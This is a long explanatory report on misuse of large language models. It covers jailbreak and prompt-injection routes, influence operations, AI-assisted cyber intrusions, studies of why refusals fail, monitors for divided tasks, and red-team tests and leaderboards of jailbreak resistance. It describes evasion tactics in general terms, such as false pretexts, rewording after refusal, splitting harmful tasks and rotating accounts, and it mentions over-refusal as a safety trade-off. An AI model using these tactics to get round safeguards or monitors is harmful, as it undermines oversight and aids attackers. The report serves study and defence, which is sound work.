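# Prompt manipulation, AI-generated disinformation and cyber misuse of large language models: the public evidence

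## Language models, their safeguards, and the two kinds of operation

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text, such as answers, essays, translations and software. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude appear often in public reports of misuse, partly because both companies publish such reports. Propagandists have used language models to write articles and run networks of fake accounts. Criminals and state spies have used them to break into computer systems and to sort what they stole. The makers try to prevent this with safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop a model from helping with harm. These include safety training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of accounts, and limits on who gets access. Some users get past the safeguards by wording a request cleverly, while others don't need to because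 their requests look like ordinary office work.

### How a request reaches a model

Three parties usually influence how a model answers: the company that trained it, the business that built a product on it, and the person typing. Anthropic calls the business an operator. OpenAI calls it a developer, and tells its models to rank the company's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's last. The operator writes standing instructions, called the "system prompt", which the model reads before each conversation and the user usually doesn't see. The model then reads the user's request, followed by any web pages, emails or files it opens. It receives all of this as text, which is one cause of the weaknesses in safeguards.

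The companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override from a larger set of defaults that they can. For example, the model may mock a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse, but it should refuse to help a user with a bomb, whatever the developer's instructions.

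Safety training attempts to build such rules into the model itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the usual methods. Developers have people rate the model's answers and train it to give answers like those rated highly. They also devise attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them, and some remove dangerous material from the training text beforehand. The visible result is a refusal, in which the model declines a request. Training makes the intended behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a statement of intended values that the company uses in training, acknowledges that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

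Classifiers are separate models that screen a language model's inputs or outputs for forbidden content. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each to detect one type of harm. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malicious software, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. Classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so they must use little compute, and they must not interfere with harmless conversations.

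Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and looks for patterns across the summaries, since each message in an automated propaganda operation can look harmless on its own. Its investigators also compare an account's activity with normal use and watch hacker forums. Anthropic penalizes misuse with a warning or a ban. Its *API safeguards tools* suggests that operators also require customers to register, restrict them to a limited set of prompts, and suspend repeat offenders.

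Companies combine these layers because each one can fail. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, records weaknesses in the safeguards of every system the institute had examined by late 2025. Such weaknesses matter more in agents, which are systems that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can log in, run commands and send messages. It consists of a model and a "scaffold", the software that gives the model tools and splits up its tasks.

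### Five routes to misuse

Prompt manipulation means that a user words, frames or arranges inputs so that a model does what it would otherwise refuse. A prompt manipulation that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and one that works across a range of harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak. Prompt manipulation does not change the model, and on a company's own service, the company can still inspect the user's account and ban it.

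In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and a model that reads the material on a user's behalf follows them. The user is often the victim. Bengio and colleagues use the term more broadly, for malicious inputs in general. Anyone comparing figures has to check which meaning each source uses, because a success rate for hidden instructions does not measure how easily a user can persuade a model to ignore its safeguards.

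A jailbreak-tuned model has lost its safeguards through further training. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model on additional examples, normally adapts it to a task such as legal drafting, but it can also undo safety training. Users then don't need clever wording to get around the safeguards. Fine-tuning a model requires either its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or a service that lets a company's customers fine-tune a model kept on the company's machines.

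An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run outside its maker's monitoring. It may well still refuse requests, since its safety training is part of the model. But it runs without the company's classifiers, accounts that staff could ban, or records that investigators could read. The maker cannot recall it either, because copies survive after a hosting site takes the original down. If someone retrains such a model to drop its refusals, it is both open-weight and jailbreak-tuned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined what makers of these models report about their safeguards and found the documentation sparse, with no mention of training algorithms designed to resist tampering. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025 that open models lagged closed ones by four to eight months, so a company's filters may restrict access to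 a given capability for less than a year.

In the fifth route, the user makes a plain request, without any manipulation, and the model complies. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that ran invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas. They asked ChatGPT to write code to automate logins, extract usernames, remove hyperlinks, format data for worksheets and polish their work reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who wanted messages that sounded engaging and less obviously foreign. A model could refuse such requests only based on who was asking and why, which a single message seldom reveals. The problem is worse in computer security, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, and a model that refused to answer them all would hamper defence. Some misuse falls between a plain request and a jailbreak,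 as when a user splits a harmful job into innocuous pieces.

### Disinformation, propaganda and influence operations

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people, rather than by mistake. Propaganda promotes a cause, a party or a government. It can be true, and its author can be named. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) both treat this concealment as central. An influence operation can therefore use only true statements. For example, an operator can post accurate facts through a hundred fake personas, and the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from the US Democratic National Committee in 2016 and then leaked were genuine.

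Nimmo explains that investigators who uncover such an operation can rarely tell whether it mattered, because they do not know what the operators were trying to achieve, they usually find the campaign after it has begun, and opinion on large political subjects has many other causes. View counts are a poor measure of impact. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg. That figure left out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, and did not show how often each person saw the material.

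Nimmo's Breakout Scale sorts influence operations into six categories by how far their breakouts go. Operators plant content at an "insertion point", and a "breakout" happens when the message spreads organically from there into a new community.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017: 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, silence within a couple of hours |
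| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout on any | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Beijing network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms, but not the mainstream media | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the press covered them |
| 4 | Mainstream media | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, which Reuters briefly reported |
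| 5 | Celebrities or politicians who repeat the message | The musician Roger Waters's false claim that the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, were fake |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The leak of the Democratic emails, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

A category describes an operation at one moment, and the operation can later move to a lower one. The category also describes potential impact, which may differ greatly from actual impact. The Internet Research Agency reached Category 6 in May 2016, when it organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged demonstrators to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people turned up on one side and about 60 on the other, and nobody was hurt.

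Low category ratings can mislead too. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts the scale for operations that aim to go viral, but finds it poorly suited to those that do not need wide exposure, such as fake personas that join a community and build relationships there. AI makes that slow, personal work cheaper. If the criticism is right, a Category 1 or 2 rating is less reassuring about AI-run personas that build relationships slowly than about a spam network.

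### Cyber operations

Cyber operations follow a more regular course. Attackers first research possible targets, their staff and their internet-facing systems. They then gain entry, for example through phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into revealing passwords), credentials stolen elsewhere or a flaw in software. A flaw for which the software's maker has no fix yet is called a zero-day. Once inside, attackers move through the network towards more valuable machines and more powerful accounts, and often leave themselves a way back in. They then copy data such as mailboxes, customer records or product designs. Criminals commonly finish with extortion, threatening to publish the data or locking the victim's files until it pays, while spies prefer to go unnoticed. Language models can assist at several of these stages, with tasks ranging from tidying the grammar of a phishing email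 to running commands inside the victim's network.

### Three questions for the evidence

Reports that people are "using AI" for propaganda or hacking cover very different situations. It helps to sort them by whether the model does what the user asked, whether the output works, and whether it reaches or harms anyone.

Compliance is the easiest thing to measure, but it is also the measure least closely tied to real harm. Researchers send a model a set of harmful requests and calculate the share it carries out, called the compliance rate. A model can comply but produce something useless, and a determined user may get past a refusal by trying once more.

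To succeed, propaganda written by a model has to persuade readers, and attack code has to run against a real system. Experiments can test both, but under easier conditions than those in the real world. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that people outside the laboratory hear competing views. Results from tests that give a model a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

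Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, so measuring it requires an estimate of what the attacker would have achieved without AI. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, applies the same standard to influence, counting only a change in behaviour measured against a counterfactual as an effect. Hardly any field evidence meets that standard. A rise in recorded cyberattacks, for instance, could come from AI or from better detection.

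AI companies are badly placed to measure what happens after an influence operation publishes its content. Anthropic can observe an operation while it is using the model to write, but loses sight of the content once it goes live. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that threat actors increasingly appear to use several AI models, so each company sees only part of their activity. Companies also tend to publish notable or novel cases, which can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. These cases do show how widely output and engagement can differ. One commercial network that Anthropic removed had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which drew little observable engagement.

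### From the first threat reports to agent-run operations

Companies have only recently begun publishing threat reports, which describe misuse they found and stopped. OpenAI started its series in early 2024, and in the two years before its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), people who misused AI typically added it to older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Anthropic's first report followed in spring 2025 and included an influence-for-hire network. In October 2025, OpenAI still saw no evidence that attackers were getting new offensive capabilities from its models, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025).

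The next month, Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored hacking campaign. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI did 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, and people stepped in only at critical decisions. The timing fits the progress in what agents could do. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the best models of late 2023 completed under 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and those of mid-2025 completed over 40%. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported a real attack that AI carried out from end to end.

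That distinction has since become less clear. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some operations ran against several victims at once for hours or days with minimal supervision, though people still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and made money from them. The attackers used familiar techniques, including stolen credentials, phishing and the exploitation of unpatched devices, but these now took less labour. Influence operations were similarly moving from individual prompts to stored files of instructions, some of which operators reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

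## Why a prompt can change what a safety-trained model does

Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but other trained tendencies can outweigh it. This is one of the earliest explanations of why rewording a request can turn a refusal into an answer, and researchers have since tested it by examining models' internals. It doesn't explain every failure, because some requests show no sign of their purpose and some harmful tasks consist of harmless parts. A model could recognise every harmful message and still help with these requests and tasks.

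### Refusal competes with other trained habits

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training. The first is that the aims of training can conflict. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but they also penalize it for refusing harmless instructions. If a user surrounds a harmful request with harmless instructions, the training to follow instructions works against the training to refuse. The second is that safety training covers much less, and less varied, text than the training from which models learn skills, so a model may be able to do something in a setting where it never learned to refuse.

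More safety training could make models harder to manipulate, but it can also make them less helpful. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, explains that developers usually combine people's judgements of an answer into a single score, so making a model more harmless can make it less helpful. Adding more safety feedback often produces a model that refuses too much. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) examines this trade-off theoretically, using small changes to a harmful input that make a model answer instead of refuse, even though it still interprets the request as harmful. Under certain conditions, preventing such changes from working conflicts with keeping the model useful.

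Wei and colleagues proposed competition as a hypothesis, and later experiments tested for it in models' internal workings. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) switched off attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and measured how often a jailbreak then succeeded. Some heads supported refusal, while others supported continuing the text.

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested four fairly small open-weight models on pairs of harmful and harmless requests that shared a topic and form. Putting the requests inside role-play framings cut refusal of the harmful ones from 41–99%, depending on the model and test set, to 0–10%. The researchers also measured how differently each model processed the harmful and harmless versions, both as it read the request and just before it began to answer. On their scale, 1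 means the difference was as strong as without role-play, and 0 means almost none of it remained. In the three models that allowed a full comparison, when role-play stopped the model from refusing, the difference was 0.75–0.80 at the request but 0.09–0.14 just before the answer. When the model still refused, the difference just before the answer was 0.26–0.30.

So the models still detected the harm, but this had less effect on what they did next. Editing a model's internal state just before it answered restored refusal, in some settings to 100%, although the researchers developed and tested those edits on the same requests. Later edits, which they tested on new requests, also reduced harmful answers. But one type of edit raised refusal of harmless requests by 34 percentage points in Meta's Llama and 87 in Google's Gemma, much as one would expect from the trade-off argument.

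For three of the four models, the experiment included a standard system message with the plain requests but not with the role-play versions, which may account for part of the fall in refusal. Gemma, the fourth model, had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the missing message is unlikely to explain the whole result. The main findings come from small models, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on closed models because the method requires access to a model's internals.

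### The same words can serve two purposes

Dual-use requests pose a different problem, because the same text can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker with links to China who told Gemini, Google's model, that questions about breaking into a system came from a security competition. Google notes that the same questions would have been benign from a real competitor. Any rule based only on the text has to refuse both people or help both, and better recognition of harmful text would not help it tell them apart.

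Political content is at least as ambiguous. Anthropic found an operator in Kenya who used Claude to write batches of 50 tweets, some of which praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. The operator asked for posts that looked spontaneous, which was a clue, but the brand promotions also posed as ordinary people's tweets. The political posts were an influence operation because of the hidden coordination behind them, which a reader could not have seen from any one tweet.

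### Harmful tasks made of harmless parts

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines a divided task as one in which a user splits a harmful goal *h* into requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ. Together the requests are enough to achieve *h*, but no single request is. A filter that checks them one at a time can classify every request correctly and still miss the goal. For instance, fraudsters who apply for remote jobs under false identities may ask for a cover letter in one conversation and interview answers in another.

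Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting up questions that a model would refuse. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models refused and weak, unguarded models usually got wrong. Asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly because it refused nearly all the questions. When a weak model split the questions up, GPT-5 answered 48% of the parts. The weak model then combined the answers and got 45–51% of the original questions right, depending on how well it had learned to split them. Splitting harmless questions made results worse, so the gain came from avoiding refusals rather than from extra computation. The test covered only biology, and correct multiple-choice answers are far less than a complete operation, but the method does not depend on the subject.

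The same researchers tested whether a defender could detect these attacks. A detector's score was the chance that it ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An off-the-shelf classifier that read one prompt at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on parts of divided tasks. A larger model improved from 0.71 to 0.86 when it could consider the most suspicious prompts from a user's whole history. False alarms still rose sharply when harmful requests made up only a small share of that history.

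Monitors are better at detecting divided tasks than at warning about them at the right time. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and tested whether a monitor's first warning fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. One monitor that read the whole conversation caught 96% of divided tasks while flagging no more than 10% of harmless conversations, but its first warning came at the right time in only 17% of cases. The highest rate for any monitor was 50%. Most of the mistimed warnings came too early, often during preparatory steps. A language model wrote the transcripts, and the main test did not include an attacker trying to evade the monitor, so real performance could well be worse.

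### Four families of manipulation

Public reports describe four broad types of prompt manipulation. A user may claim a false role or purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that state-linked hackers were still posing as security experts. A user may describe the same work in neutral terms after a model objects or refuses, as the people behind campaigns aimed at the Central African Republic and Malaysia did with Claude. A user may split a task into requests that each look routine. A user may also keep instruction files that the model reads in every session, so that it always starts with the operation's aims and rules.

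These families overlap. For example, a standing file can include a false role, and a neutral label can make one part of a divided task look more ordinary.

### What repeated tries add up to

Users can also try again after a refusal, so a safeguard that stops 98% of attempts offers much less protection against a persistent attacker than that figure suggests. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that all *n* tries fail is (1−*p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−*p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.02, an attacker has about an even chance of success after 35 tries and an 87% chance after 100.

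But real tries are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. An average success rate of 2% could mean that 2% of harmful requests always succeed and the rest never do. In that case, a hundred tries at a randomly chosen request would have a 2% chance of success, the same as a single try. Attackers also learn, which makes the formula underestimate their chances. The hacker in Google's competition example got a refusal, then found a pretext that worked and reused it for phishing and other parts of the attack. Once an attacker has such a pretext, the next request may have a far better chance than 2%.

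The formula also assumes that failed tries have no consequences. But repeated refusals on a company's own service can draw attention to an account. If, for illustration, each failed try had a 5% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban would be *p*/(*p* + 0.05(1−*p*)), or about 29%. An attacker with spare accounts can start again, and one running an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't need an account.

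### Why no filter can be perfect

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that better engineering could not remove these failures if a filter has to judge outputs by their meaning. They also pointed out that users can assemble forbidden material from permitted pieces, so a filter could enforce its rule on every output and still fail to prevent the harm.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and calls a filter exact if it blocks those outputs and no others. It shows that if a model can produce any finite string of text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not.

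No filter can correctly judge every program a model might write, because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). Adding a harmful action to the end of a harmless program creates a new program that performs the action if and only if the original one stops. A filter that always judged such programs correctly would therefore solve the halting problem. If a policy is undecidable, every filter for it misjudges infinitely many outputs, because a finite number of errors could be listed and corrected.

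The theorem's practical implications are limited. Real models have a maximum output length, so their set of possible outputs is finite. An exact filter for a finite set exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. The theorem also does not set a minimum error rate in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues extend their argument to messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but only for an idealized recipient who carries out every instruction exactly. They say this is not a theorem about persuasion, so it does not prove that a propaganda filter must fail.

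Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the more practical constraint that a filter has to run faster than the model it protects. In their proof, a user hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which uses cryptography to conceal a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. They also prove a related result for filters on outputs, which holds even for some filters that run longer than the model.

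Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these results show that models with this weakness can exist, but not that any model on the market has it. The researchers accept that their constructed models may look contrived, but reply that seemingly contrived weaknesses have been exploited before. In 2016, a thief used a flaw once considered theoretical to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a fair warning against promising perfect filters, but it is little evidence of how often current ones fail.

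### Safeguards only have to raise the cost

An imperfect safeguard can still be useful if it makes misuse slower, more expensive or riskier. Glukhov and colleagues themselves concluded that companies should treat filtering as a security problem, and Amer and colleagues recommend that rules state a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the type of attacker. Tests of jailbreak resistance try to measure how much current safeguards hinder misuse.

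Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for the minimum expected loss from misuse. If an attacker accounts for a share α of all uses, gets forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. A low average error rate does not guarantee a low σ, because attackers look for the filter's mistakes. A company can reduce σ with better filters, α with bans, and λ with limits on what an agent may do.

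A monitor that sees every action a program takes and can stop each one can block a specified list of harmful actions without error. This works for an agent on a company's own systems, but not when the company only supplies text or code that an attacker uses elsewhere.

A company that judges whole accounts also sees evidence that no single prompt contains. An Iranian state-sponsored group claimed in its prompts to Gemini to be working on a university project, but also pasted in a script that revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used the mistake to disrupt the wider campaign.

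Safeguards that make a model harder to misuse are less useful when the attacker has an easy alternative. Brown and colleagues define uplift as the success rate with a strong, guarded model minus the rate with a weak, unguarded one. On an older set of harmful chemistry, biology and cybercrime requests, most of the models they tested, including weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak. For tasks that easy, a refusal from the best model does little to hinder an attacker. Writing a passable political post is probably one of these tasks, while finding a new flaw in well-defended software is more likely to require a stronger model.

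Account monitoring can also miss misuse because it assumes that one account corresponds to one user. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Google has seen attackers register new accounts automatically. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, which mixed the attacks with the legitimate owners' traffic.

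## Tests of how well safeguards resist jailbreaks

If safeguards only have to make misuse harder, testers need to measure how much harder. They do this by attacking a model themselves, which is called red-teaming, and recording how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute counts hours of expert time, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates a cost in dollars. By both measures, some models are now hard to jailbreak, while others can still be jailbroken with publicly known techniques.

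### How a test works

Testers start with a set of harmful requests that the model should refuse. They look for a jailbreak while the company's safeguards are running, then check how many of the requests the model answers. The institute works with the companies, sometimes before a model's release, and tells them what it finds so they can fix the weaknesses. FAR.AI wrote its own requests and sent them through the companies' programming interfaces.

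Both organisations look for universal jailbreaks, because a single harmful answer is of little use to someone with a long project. But testers define "universal" differently. The institute requires answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. FAR.AI requires success on more than 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. Anthropic reserves the word for a jailbreak that unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviour. The same attack can therefore be universal under one definition but not another, which caused some confusion in June 2026.

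### Ten minutes or seven hours

In its December 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though some took much more effort than others. The institute attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

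That is real progress, but the comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended domains. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, calls expert time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends on which attacks the experts already know. It is also a poor guide to how an ordinary user would fare. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But a novice who finds a working jailbreak online doesn't have to develop one, and that kind of attack worked on the first system.

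Other comparisons show that progress has been uneven. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to five hours. The institute also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, even within a protected category.

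The institute found only a weak link between models' scientific knowledge and their resistance to attack. It used data from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked a range of models. Scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes improvements in resistance mostly to the money and effort that companies put into defences, including classifiers.

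The gap between five hours and 10 minutes supports this explanation, since the model was the same in both cases. Companies aim some of their classifiers at biological misuse alone, so other requests face fewer barriers. But part of the gap may arise because detailed questions about weaponising a pathogen have few innocent uses, so a company can block them without annoying many customers.

### The test of GPT-5.5

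Safeguards of this kind are harder to apply to computer security because so many requests are dual-use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out anything related to cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model to sort that content by type of threat and block high-risk answers.

The institute tested these safeguards in April 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In its system card for the model, OpenAI reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final setup because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

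OpenAI also hired outside red-teamers, and says the launch version blocked all the severe cyber jailbreaks they had found and verified. A company can train a classifier to catch attacks it has already seen, so blocking them doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new one.

The biology tests give a better idea of what classifiers contribute. Persistent experts could get GPT-5.5 itself to fail, but the separate reasoning classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks.

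### A price for each model

The institute doesn't name the systems it compares, so customers can't tell from its comparisons which models are weak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on every system they tested and named the systems in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from FAR.AI.

The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The test set contained 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Because testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, the team screened the combinations on small samples and ran only those that passed on the full set.

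An automated grader checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content. In the July 2026 results, the newest models fell into two groups.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert designs | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
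| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. In the cyber domain alone, the price of finding one fell to $24, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They are useful for ranking models by how hard a jailbreak is to find, but they aren't what a criminal would pay.

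Expertise helped a great deal against the two weaker models, but the expert's attacks did best in the same domains as random attacks. The expert's designs included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

The grader probably made all the models look somewhat safer than they were. A human check of 600 answers found that it had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology the grader missed 33% of successful attacks, so even a perfect jailbreak could fall below the threshold. Its errors vary between attacks, and it still counted 10 biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 as universal, but a zero for biology should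 be treated with some caution.

Even if none of 1,000 randomly drawn combinations succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A pool of 100 million combinations could therefore still contain about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

Timm and colleagues' most important omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on how the model responded to the last. They left these out because of their cost, but acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. They also tested only chat, not agents. The results for GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of attack might matter. It withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations around the start of July, less than three months after the institute had broken its safeguards in six hours.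 OpenAI's fixes and the human experts' freedom to adapt may together explain the difference, but the two tests differ in too many ways to say how much each contributed.

Attackers can also automate adaptive attacks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Companies have responded with their own automated searches. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks before attackers could find them.

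A leaderboard like this goes out of date within months. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it places in its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical", and says needs stronger safeguards. FAR.AI's July results for GPT-5.6 Sol don't show whether those safeguards work.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a single jailbreak led to a commercial model being taken off the market. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

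On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either version. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics about its security concern, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

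Outsiders had to guess which jailbreak the government meant. SiliconANGLE (2026) connected the order with a post by Davies on the day of the release, which said the institute had developed a jailbreak for single questions and answers within hours and had made "substantial progress" towards a universal one. CNAS adds that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the institute extended the attack to agentic work within days.

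Anthropic nevertheless said on 12 June, and again on 30 June, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Its statements are compatible with the institute's if the institute's attack worked in long tasks but covered too few kinds of cyber request to count as universal. The statements would be easier to compare if everyone used the same definition of a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the trigger was the government learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify a number of software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

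In its defence, Anthropic said this gave attackers nothing new. When it tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that government recalls over findings like this would essentially stop all new releases. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is the right kind of evidence because it measures how much a model adds to attackers' abilities, rather than only whether it complies with their requests.

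Still, the researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, which were supposed to block that type of use, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* points out. Anthropic answers that it deliberately blocks more than it needs to. Its classifiers stop dangerous and ambiguous requests, as well as some that are probably harmless, and it calls this last group a "safety margin". In its view, the Amazon researchers got into this margin but didn't reach anything dangerous.

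The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also said that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

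In return, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. Fortune (2026) read this as an attempt to avoid further delays. The Center for AI Safety expected government involvement to become normal for other companies too. By late June, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Other testers found that Fable 5 was hard to jailbreak but not immune. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, a post from the security company 0DIN, Hall (2026) counted 11 previously known jailbreaks that worked on the model's first day. 0DIN had counted 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Some of that drop could reflect the age of the jailbreaks, since people usually develop them against the models available at the time. The suspension also cut the testing short. Still, the drop agrees with FAR.AI's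 results, and the 11 working jailbreaks don't contradict its finding of zero universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can work without being universal.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

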